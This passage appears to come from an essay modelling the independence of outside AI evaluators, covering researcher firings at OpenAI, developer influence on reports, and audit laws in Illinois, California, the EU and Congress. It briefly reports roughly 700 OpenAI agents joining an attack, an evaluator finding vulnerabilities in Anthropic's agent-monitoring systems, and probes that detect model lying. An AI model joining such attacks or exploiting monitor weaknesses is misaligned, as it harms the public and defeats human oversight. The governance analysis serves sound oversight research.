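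OpenAI says it fired them because they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, not because they raised safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with that person on Signal, a messaging app. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

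All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a statement in which Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he did it. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he calls the official reason a pretext.

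Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Hugging Face report, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving reporters any confidential information. The public statements do not show which account of the dismissals is right.

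Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may discourage other employees from helping evaluators, because employees may not know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, and nobody has measured how many employees feel this way. Korbak wants developers to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors.

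The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI instead signed the new agreement with METR in November, but all three see that month's agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says that in the week he left, evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised them far more.

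### How developers have affected published reports

The clearest evidence that a developer has influenced an evaluator's report comes from the Hugging Face investigation, because its authors disclosed much of what happened. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30, to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

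Wijk and colleagues also admit to a less direct influence. METR needs good relationships with developers, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. These concerns could influence them without OpenAI making a threat or offering money. They say the concerns affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by their main claims and conclusions.

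The report still included damaging findings despite the influence. It revealed that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, and The Wall Street Journal credits it with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. The admitted effects concern how the authors presented their findings, and readers cannot tell from the admission which passages were affected.

METR's review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 provides weaker evidence. METR did the work without payment and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit that summary. Anthropic could therefore have influenced the summary, but this does not show that it changed any finding.

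Other evidence shows only that evaluators have a reason to please developers. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some people involved in its evaluations have close personal relationships with them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise have probably worked together before. Accenture's other business with Anthropic also gives Faculty a motive for leniency, but does not show that Faculty has been lenient.

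Reuters's reporting on the negotiations described arguments and redactions, but no case in which a developer paid for a favourable finding or withdrew access because of an unfavourable one. This is only weak evidence that neither has ever happened, because an evaluator that dropped a finding to keep its access would have little reason to say so.

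## Testing the bargaining assumptions on AI evaluators

An AI developer usually chooses its evaluator, sets the terms of access and decides whether to invite the evaluator back, so its bargaining weight is probably above 1/2. Proposition 2 of Mookherjee and Tsumagari implies that an inspector adds nothing when the firm's weight is that high, so a regulator could ignore AI evaluators and deal with developers alone. But the proof relies on assumptions about where the inspector's signal comes from, what the two sides can trade and what the inspector wants. Most of these assumptions don't hold for AI evaluation. Some of the failures make evaluators more useful than the proposition implies, and others make them less useful.

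### A signal that the developer supplies

In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the inspector receives the signal automatically and at no cost. They note that a fixed cost would lower the inspector's value, which is also true of AI evaluators. The larger problem is that an AI evaluator gets most of its signal from the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels of assurance by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and they place the best current practice at the lowest. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, the outside researchers could not query the main model involved.

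In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an evaluator loses when it sees less of a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the size of each probe, the number of examples it had, and whether it saw only the model's answers or also the hidden layers, where the model does its intermediate calculations.

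In the first audit, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. In the second audit, the probe had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. A probe that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, however much data or computing power it had.

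The third audit tested whether probes could detect when a large language model was lying, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes did not transfer well to new kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

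An evaluator can therefore make up for missing access in some audits by buying computing power or asking a released model more questions. Refusing access gives a developer little leverage in those audits. It gives the most leverage when the evaluator is checking whether the developer is faking its answers, because a well-chosen fake looks like a real answer. The first two experiments used small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures are weak evidence about frontier AI. They also measured only access to a model's internals, not to staff, logs or training records.

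A developer can also adapt to what an evaluator is allowed to see. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who can extract only limited detail from each set of statistics, to protect the people in the data. The auditor decides where to look, and the developer can then exploit the blind spots that the privacy protection creates. For example, if evaluators could read the records of coding tasks but not research tasks, a developer would have less reason to fix problems in its research systems.

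The theorem's first assumption, that the inspector always has a true signal to sell or suppress, is too optimistic here because an AI evaluator may have no true signal to report.

### What the developer knows about the findings

In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the firm sees everything that the inspector sees. This is often nearly true of AI evaluations, since evaluators work on the developer's systems and show the developer their drafts. But evaluators sometimes find things that the developer has missed. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

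Keeping an evaluator's findings secret from the developer may not protect the evaluator, even if the developer then can't tell what the evaluator's silence is worth. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's argument for Proposition 2 seems to hold even when the firm can't see the inspector's signal. The regulator pays the inspector according to the reports it receives, so the inspector can guarantee itself the same minimum pay whatever the signal was. The firm can offer that amount and keep the rest without knowing the signal. An inspector who cares only about money will accept the same offer whether the finding is catastrophic or trivial.

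Keeping the finding secret from the developer starts to matter when the evaluator also cares about what it found. Suppose that minor and serious findings are equally likely. The evaluator would need at least 1 to stay silent about a minor finding and 9 about a serious one, and its silence is worth 2 and 12 to the developer. If the developer knew the finding, it would buy silence in both cases. If it doesn't know, offering 9 every time would buy silence worth only 7 on average. It does better to offer 1, which the evaluator accepts only if the finding is minor. So the evaluator reveals serious findings, even though the developer would have paid 9 to hide them.

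This protection ends when the developer reads the draft. An evaluator keeps it longer by committing to publish its results before showing them to the developer, or by first depositing a sealed copy with a third party. So a hidden signal makes an evaluator more useful than the theorem implies, but only in combination with motives that the theorem leaves out.

### Access as payment and as punishment

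The theorem assumes that side payments are money. Developers do pay some evaluators, but they also give them access, free use of models and staff time. In the earlier condition for deterring bribes, reward ≥ (1 − λ)D, λ is the share of a payment's value lost on the way to the inspector. Access can be worth more to the evaluator than it costs the developer, which makes λ negative. For example, an account on the developer's systems may cost the developer 2 and be worth 8 to an evaluator, so λ is −3. A developer with a stake D of 10 could then offer benefits worth up to 40, and a regulator would need a reward of at least 40 to match them. The developer doesn't have to hide the payment, since granting access to an evaluator looks like ordinary cooperation.

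Access works less well than cash as a bribe in one respect. A developer that worries about leaks may consider even a small grant of access more harmful than a minor finding, so it may not try to suppress the finding. But overall this failure makes evaluators easier to influence than the theorem assumes.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that evaluators' independence depends on control over resources. They studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI and recorded who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who designed the tests but depended on others for resources never achieved more than partial independence. This evidence is limited because Adan and colleagues count the ability to keep an evaluation going as part of independence, so relying on somebody else's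 computers counts against an evaluator by definition.

Access also changes how threats work, and this is where AI evaluation departs furthest from the theorem. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's protective message guards against damaging reports, and the inspector who sends it already has the signal. An AI developer doesn't need to report anything. Before the evaluator has a signal, the developer can refuse to start the evaluation, delay it until days before release, or leave out the relevant logs.

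If the regulator pays the evaluator 3 for declaring a test incomplete, the evaluator is safe from financial pressure, but the regulator learns nothing about the model.

The regulator also has to decide how to treat the developer after an incomplete test. Suppose a developer earns 12 after a clean report and 8 after an adverse one. If it earns 10 after an incomplete test, a developer that expects an adverse report will block the test and gain 2. The regulator can prevent this by lowering the 10 to 8. But then an evaluator can threaten to report "incomplete" when the developer deserves a clean report. The developer would lose 4, so the evaluator can demand up to 4 to give the clean report. No single payoff for an incomplete test prevents both problems, because it would have to be at most 8 to prevent blocking and at least 12 to prevent the threat.

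The regulator needs somebody to determine who caused the gap. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes an arbitration authority with the final word on disputes over access. A company that objects to a request would have to offer an alternative, and the authority would decide whether to accept it. The paper also proposes that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding, so that a company cannot escape a bad result by withholding information. The numbers above suggest that such a finding works only alongside arbitration, since otherwise it either rewards the developer for blocking tests or lets the evaluator threaten honest developers.

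### A small model of lost access

A developer can still threaten to withhold the next evaluation after one has taken place. The following model of that threat is new, and its numbers are invented.

An evaluator has found something that the developer would rather keep quiet. Publishing the finding is worth 3 to the evaluator, which gains in reputation and in attracting donations. Access to the developer is worth 2 a round, starting from the next round, but the developer will never let the evaluator back in if it publishes. Let δ be the continuation factor, meaning the value today of receiving 1 in the next round, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason. Future access is then worth

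2δ/(1 − δ).

Future access is worth 2 when δ is 0.5, so the evaluator publishes, but it is worth 8 when δ is 0.8, so the evaluator stays silent. The decision changes at δ = 0.6, where access is worth 3.

Strausz's certifier stayed honest because it cared about its future income, which came from buyers who would punish it for lying. An AI evaluator depends on the developer for access, and the developer may punish honest criticism. A long relationship therefore gives the evaluator more to lose by criticising the developer's systems, although it also helps the evaluator understand them better.

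The next table keeps δ at 0.8 and changes one part of the model at a time, except in the fifth row, which adds another change to the one in the fourth.

| Change | Gain from publishing | Expected loss of access | Evaluator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | Stay silent |
| Other work replaces 1.5 of the 2 a round | 3 | 2 | Publish |
| A second, equally valuable developer also shuts it out | 3 | 16 | Stay silent |
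| A mission adds 6 to the value of publishing | 9 | 8 | Publish |
| The mission also doubles the value of access | 9 | 16 | Stay silent |
| The developer carries out the threat one time in four | 3 | 2 | Publish |

Access to other developers protects an evaluator unless those developers also take offence, which Wijk and colleagues feared and which is the assumption in the third row. Working on released models is safer, and Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that it can replace access for some questions.

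The fourth and fifth rows concern the assumption that the inspector cares only about money. This plainly fails for METR, whose policy is to refuse payment from developers. A mission makes silence more painful, so the theorem is too pessimistic about such evaluators. But a mission can also make access more valuable, if the evaluator believes that having access lets it prevent harm. It might then hide a problem now to keep its access in case it finds a worse one later. This makes sense only if the later finding will be big enough to publish. In the first row, the evaluator hides every finding worth less than 8, so if none is ever worth more, it will never publish anything adverse.

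Evaluators may also sympathise with developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing shared friendships and similar views about AI risk among evaluators and developers' employees. In Mookherjee and colleagues' model, such sympathy never helps the regulator.

The last row reflects the cost of replacing an evaluator. Suppose a more compliant evaluator would save the developer 1 a round, which is worth 4 at the same continuation factor. The developer does better to keep its current evaluator if vetting and training a replacement, and explaining the change to the public, would cost 5, but not if they would cost 3. An evaluator who doesn't know the developer's costs, but thinks replacement is only 25% likely, expects to lose 2 by publishing, and so publishes.

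Silence can also affect how carefully developers behave. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game between two AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers. If both choose at random, as they do in the game's equilibrium, the share of good answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

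If an evaluator's reward for each catch is 10, its audit cost is 1 and its false-alarm cost is 2, then under the formula the developer behaves well 75% of the time. If each catch also loses the evaluator access worth 8, the net reward falls to 2 and good behaviour falls to 25%. Raising the developer's penalty doesn't change how often it behaves well in this equilibrium, because the evaluator responds by auditing less. Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI models in training do not necessarily settle at the equilibrium, and companies may not either.

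### Bargaining power that shifts

Mookherjee and Tsumagari treat the bargaining weight α as a fixed number that the regulator knows, but in AI it can change within months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic had more to gain from a respected outsider's approval, which may explain their promises in September. The weaker terms of OpenAI's November agreements suggest that the evaluators had already lost some of their new power, or that they never had as much as the promises implied.

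Not knowing α does little harm when the developer is clearly the stronger party, because the theorem's result is the same for every α from 1/2 up. It matters more when the evaluator is stronger, because the regulator then has to set its payments according to α. In the earlier one-good example with a price of 0.52 after a "high" report, the regulator needs a lump sum of 0.0037 if the inspector has all the power and 0.0042 if α is 0.40. A regulator that overestimates the inspector's power will set the lump sum too low, and the inspector can again gain by threatening to report "low".

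Because bargaining power can shift, the regulator can also try to shift it to its advantage. The main proposals change who pays evaluators, who assigns them, how many there are and whether a developer can shut them out.

### Pooled funding and assignment by a third party

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would choose evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them. A company could object to an evaluator's qualifications or conflicts of interest but could not pick a friendlier one. They compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

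Their models include the fees that drug companies pay for reviews of new medicines in the United States, and the levy that funds oversight of American auditors. They are warier of voluntary arrangements such as Meta's trust for its Oversight Board, which began with $130 million but depends on Meta to add more money.

In the access model, an evaluator that publishes loses 2 a round, and pooled funding removes only the part of that loss that comes from the developer's fee. If the fee is 0.5, the evaluator still loses access worth 1.5 a round. At a continuation factor of 0.8, that loss is worth 6, so the evaluator stays silent. Pooled funding would lead it to publish only if the fee made up more than 1.25 of the 2. If an evaluator already refuses payment, the fund doesn't reduce its loss, though the fund might pay for the computing power that the evaluator now accepts from developers.

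Random assignment does more to protect truthful reporting. Suppose an administrator draws one of ten evaluators at random each round. An evaluator then expects to return to the same developer only one round in ten. Even if the developer could ban it, the lost access would be worth 0.8, which is too little to stop it from publishing. This protection weakens if developers share a blacklist, and it fails if the developer gives every assigned evaluator too little access to find anything.

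Rotation also means that each new embedded evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. This was a smaller problem for Gujarat's pollution auditors, who took the same kinds of readings at every plant. Charnock and colleagues count familiarity with a developer's systems among the main benefits of embedding, and they recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A compromise would be to assign evaluators for fixed terms of a year or two that neither side can shorten or renew.

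The fund would also have to decide what to pay for. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, with no extra pay for finding more failures. This avoids rewarding false accusations, but like any flat pay, it does nothing to deter secret payments. To deter those, their plan relies on an oversight body that checks a sample of completed evaluations and can revoke an evaluator's licence.

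*Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back if it discovers wrongdoing that the regulator missed. The paper favours the second, which punishes silence directly. In the access model, silence leaves the evaluator 5 better off than publishing, so if hidden problems come to light one time in four, the evaluator must stand to lose more than 20 to prefer publishing. In *Both eyes open*, though, only high-quality regulators can detect unsafe conduct, so the payment gives regulators a reason to improve. If a developer kept out a good evaluator, the payment would not help the evaluator and might punish it for the developer's secrecy.

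### Several evaluators

Adding evaluators should make a problem harder to hide, because the developer has to keep all of them silent, but in the access model this fails when each evaluator would lose more than it gains by publishing. Five evaluators who would each gain 3 and lose 8 all stay silent. The developer gives up little by granting access, so it may give up hardly more to keep five evaluators quiet than to keep one quiet.

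Extra evaluators help if they differ. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being the kind that publishes, perhaps because it has other work or a strong mission. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of five publishes is 67%. If all five have the same funders, friends and hopes of future access, it could be close to 20%.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) predicts a large and varied supply of outside evaluators and mentions thousands of people willing to look for risks. A developer could hardly threaten them all, and most have no special access to lose. But they need access to a model and the developer's permission to test it, and few will see a model before its release.

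A regulator could also make evaluators check each other. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes this for add-ons to language models. Auditors each put down a deposit and vote on whether an add-on is malicious, and those on the losing side forfeit part of it. The paper simulated 600 rounds of voting with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, and five of the 20 voted in each round. The deposits of fully honest auditors grew from 100 to about 189. Malicious auditors lost nearly all their reputation, which determined the weight of their votes.

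The result assumes an honest majority. Suppose 11 of 20 equally weighted evaluators depend on the same developer and falsely vote that its model is safe. The nine who report the truth lose the vote and forfeit their deposits. Such a voting scheme would punish honest evaluators when most evaluators are compromised, which is when the public most needs honest ones.

### Access that does not depend on the findings

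If a developer must give an evaluator the same access whatever the evaluator publishes, the evaluator's expected loss from publishing falls to zero in the model, and it publishes any finding that has some value to it. Of the proposed remedies, this one addresses the cause most directly.

Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on access in advance. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse and explained it to them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. The waiting periods matter because a developer that can no longer bargain with access can still offer auditors jobs.

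*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model. It assumes that access is settled, so the company cannot refuse the audit and the auditor already knows the facts it needs about the model and the data. The paper suggests these facts could come from registries under the EU's AI Act and from investigative powers under EU data protection law. The company then decides how thoroughly to delete the data, and the auditor decides how intensively to inspect.

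Guaranteed access can still lose much of its value. If a developer's staff stop answering questions after a critical report, access worth 2 a round might be worth only 1. The evaluator then loses 4 by publishing, so it goes back to staying silent. An evaluator therefore needs a way to complain about poor cooperation as well as outright refusal, and somebody other than the developer to rule on the complaint. Whether a statute could secure this depends on what regulators and developers can commit to.

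### When the theorem is too pessimistic, and when it is too optimistic

The strongest reason to think the theorem too pessimistic is that an evaluator can tell a developer something it wants to know but doesn't. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the firm learns nothing from the inspector, so the two can only conceal or reveal what both already know. METR discovered weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which was useful to Anthropic. A developer with all the bargaining power would still want such findings, and the public benefits from the repair even if it never reads the report.

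The theorem also assumes that the firm and the inspector can agree on any report. An evaluator's evidence often consists of transcripts and logs, which others could check against the original records. If neither side can convincingly forge that evidence, the situation is closer to Khalil and colleagues' model, in which an inspector can be worth hiring even when the firm holds all the power. The Hugging Face report shows that adverse findings can come out even when evaluators depend on the developer for access.

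Mookherjee and Tsumagari's theorem that the inspector is worthless can still be too optimistic. In their model, the regulator understands that a powerful firm dictates the report, so at worst it ignores the report or doesn't hire the inspector. A real regulator might believe the report and end up worse off than it would be without an inspector.

Suppose that society gains 10 from the release of a safe AI model and loses 30 from the release of a dangerous one, and that 30% of models are dangerous. A regulator that can block releases and has no other evidence should block them all, because society would lose 2 on average from each release. Now suppose an evaluator gives every model a clean report, and the regulator wrongly thinks that only 10% of models with clean reports are dangerous. It expects society to gain 6 on average from each release, so it approves them all. Society then loses 2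 per release on average. It would have lost nothing without the evaluator, because the regulator would have blocked every release.

The theorem also implies, too optimistically, that a regulator can make an inspector useful by giving it more bargaining power than the firm. More power in negotiating over the report does not help an evaluator who never receives the relevant logs. The theorem is thus most likely to overstate evaluators' usefulness when the developer already knows a fact and wants to hide it, because the developer then knows which access to refuse. Underestimates are most likely for faults that the developer also wants to find, such as holes in its own security.

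## Testing the commitment assumptions on AI evaluators

The contracts in the earlier models work only if the regulator announces rewards and penalties before anyone reports, and later pays or collects them even if it would rather not. AI evaluators usually work without such a regulator. The developer writes the contract, and nobody else pays the evaluator for an honest report or compensates it for the access it may lose. The Illinois law, the first in a US state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, still lets a developer drop an auditor whose report it disliked.

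### A regulator that cannot promise leniency

Without a regulator's contract, nobody pays the reward that would outbid a bribe or the guaranteed minimum that would let a threatened inspector refuse a side contract. The firm in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model could also threaten the inspector with the regulator's fine for mismatched reports, but a developer can't make that threat because there is no such fine.

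Developers also lose because nobody can commit to treating them leniently for being open. Suppose a developer suspects that one of its monitoring systems has failed, and an outside evaluator could confirm it. The regulator announces a fine of 2 if the developer lets the evaluator in, and 10 if the fault comes to light some other way, which happens 40% of the time. If the developer believes the announcement, it lets the evaluator in, because keeping the evaluator out would cost it 4 on average. But once the regulator has read the report, it could collect 10 instead of 2. A developer that expects this keeps the evaluator out, and the regulator then learns of only 40% of such faults.

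Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new act, warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act does not reduce the penalty for a fault that the developer's own auditor found. A legislature could write a reduction into the statute, so that an official could not withdraw it after reading the report.

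Connecticut instead rewards companies for passing. Kalkar and colleagues report that, under a pilot scheme the state created in May 2026, companies whose systems pass verification can get help with their defence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to invite an evaluator. It also makes a false clean report more valuable, so an evaluator would need a larger reward to refuse a bribe to write one.

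### Why a developer's threats are easy to believe

The firm in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model had to convince the inspector that it would choose its report by tossing a coin, whereas an AI developer only has to stop inviting the evaluator back. The developer doesn't have to give a reason, and it may have an innocent one, such as a limited budget or a fear of leaks. The more hopeful results for weak collusion therefore give little reassurance about AI evaluators.

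Shutting out one evaluator can become worthwhile for a developer if it also deters another. In an earlier example, the developer would gain 4 and lose 5 by replacing an evaluator with a more compliant one, so its threat to do so was empty. Now suppose that a second evaluator, after seeing the first shut out, would drop a finding that would have reduced the developer's payoff by 3. The developer would then gain 7 and lose 5 by carrying out the threat.

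There are only a few leading developers and a few dozen evaluators, so others in the field usually see how a developer treats an evaluator. Customers and legislators may never find out, because evaluators get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms, according to Brundage and colleagues, the public rarely sees. This secrecy helps a developer that wants to frighten evaluators without alarming anyone else.

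### Promises not to retaliate

A careful developer would gain from being able to commit not to withdraw access from evaluators who report serious problems. If the public believes that evaluators hide such problems to keep their access, even an accurate clean report does little for the developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI attempted this kind of commitment with the promises they made in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for embedded evaluators. An evaluator can't enforce a public promise in court, but a company that breaks one may lose public trust.

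This penalty works only if outsiders can recognise a broken promise. "Employee-like access" can describe many arrangements, and the dispute over OpenAI's November agreements was partly about whether they fit the description. A published contract that gave a named evaluator access to all training logs until a fixed date would leave less to argue about, though the developer could still choose a different evaluator afterwards.

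### Binding the evaluator to publish

An evaluator can also defeat a threat by binding itself to publish whatever it finds, because the developer then gains nothing by threatening it.

Several proposals would at least partly have this effect. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing begins, stating the question, the methods and the evidence they need, and to document and justify any later change. An evaluator could not then quietly drop a test that went badly. If evaluators also published every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, readers would notice a missing report. Neither measure helps if the contract lets the developer block publication.

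A developer may also refuse to admit an evaluator that is certain to publish. Suppose the developer would lose 10 from a serious finding and gain 3 from a credible clean report. If it thinks a serious finding is 20% likely, it expects to lose 2 and gain 2.4, so it admits the evaluator. If it privately thinks the chance is 50%, it expects to lose 5 and gain 1.5, so it refuses. Unless the law obliges every developer to accept an evaluation, the developers that think a serious finding is most likely will therefore refuse, and their refusal is evidence against them.

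### What Illinois and California require

Illinois imposes such a duty through the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes further than earlier laws in California and New York, which require developers to disclose how they manage risks but not to undergo an audit.

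California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 into law on 9 September, CIO Dive reported. Under SB 813, a state agency will decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may sell the audits that the law covers.

| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer accept an evaluation? | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | No |
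| What can the evaluator see? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but pay cannot depend on the results | The developer may pay market rates, but pay cannot depend on the results |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | Approved verifiers report on their methods and funding, with no duty to publish findings |

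The California entries for access, payment and publication follow the text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law explicitly makes hiring a verifier voluntary. It is valuable mainly because the state can withdraw its approval from a verifier that misrepresents something in an audit report or has a conflict of interest. This gives a verifier something to lose by lying for a developer, provided that developers want to use state-approved verifiers. But the agency has until 2028 just to write the criteria and procedures.

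An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A developer can therefore still let an auditor expect a job, as long as the two don't discuss it until the audit is over. The law also protects whistleblowers who work for an auditor from retaliation by the auditor, but not by the developer.

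### Where the Illinois law falls short

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the act, including whether it has written a safety framework and follows it. Auditors don't have to test the developer's models. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

The right of access is the act's most valuable addition, since lost access is the main threat against evaluators. The developer can still limit how auditors use what they see, for example by making them read documents on its premises without taking notes. The act doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute over whether a document is "reasonably necessary". Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, so an auditor that doesn't receive the logs it requested can't go to court under the act. Even the highest penalty for a repeated violation, $3 million, is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly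 revenue.

The payment rules have a similar gap. The developer can't pay more for a favourable report this year, but it decides whether to hire the auditor again next year. The act also bars an auditor and a developer from having a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a joint sales business, like the one Accenture has with Anthropic, would disqualify an auditor.

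The developer has to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the act doesn't forbid dismissing an auditor before the report is finished. A developer that expected a bad report could replace the auditor, and as long as the second auditor finished in time, the public might never hear of the first. A law could prevent this by making developers announce such dismissals and letting the dismissed auditor explain what happened.

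The act protects safety staff who report dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside auditors, so a researcher whom a developer fired for talking to an auditor could not rely on this part of the law.

Auditors get no protection from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and Brundage and colleagues both recommend safe harbours, which would protect people from legal action for testing AI systems in good faith. However, a safe harbour wouldn't oblige the developer to invite the evaluator back.

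### The European Union, Congress and the White House

The European Commission comes closest to the regulator in the theory. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Experts appointed by the Commission don't need an invitation from the developer, so the developer can't threaten not to invite them again.

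But the Commission doesn't have to use this power, and most evaluators will continue to work for developers directly. Charnock and colleagues quote a voluntary code of practice under the AI Act, whose signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The Commission's power may still strengthen ordinary evaluators, since a developer that turns them away now risks the Commission sending someone it can't refuse.

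In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in October. The bill would require two kinds of check. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough, and separate auditors would check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. The verifiers would report every six months and the auditors every year. Developers would hire the auditors themselves, much as in Illinois.

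The bill penalises silence more heavily than the state laws do. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. A verifier that knew of a flaw would thus have good reason to report it in writing, whatever the developer threatened.

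The same rule could punish a verifier for a developer's secrecy. If the developer withholds the logs that would have revealed a flaw, the verifier never reports the flaw and so can't use the defence when the flaw causes harm. Verifiers would be safer if the defence also covered those that had reported being refused access and declined to give a verdict.

The bill would also give developers more to lose. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the government could order a developer to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits, so they could not later fill gaps Congress had left. Kalkar and colleagues note that an earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

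Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, evaluators cannot enforce any terms on access, appointment, payment or publication, and a developer that broke the accord would risk only its reputation.

### What the public can infer from silence

Most of these arrangements let the developer keep some findings from the public. If the public assumed the worst whenever a developer withheld something, developers would have little reason to withhold anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

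Suppose an evaluator finds a problem with a severity between 0 and 10, with every severity equally likely. The developer can block the finding but can't change it, and wants the public to think the problem is minor. If the public treats a missing finding as average, with a severity of 5, any developer with a finding below 5 gains by publishing it. The findings still missing then lie between 5 and 10 and average 7.5, so developers with findings below 7.5 publish too. The average of the rest rises to 8.75, and so on, until only a developer with the worst possible finding has nothing to gain by publishing.

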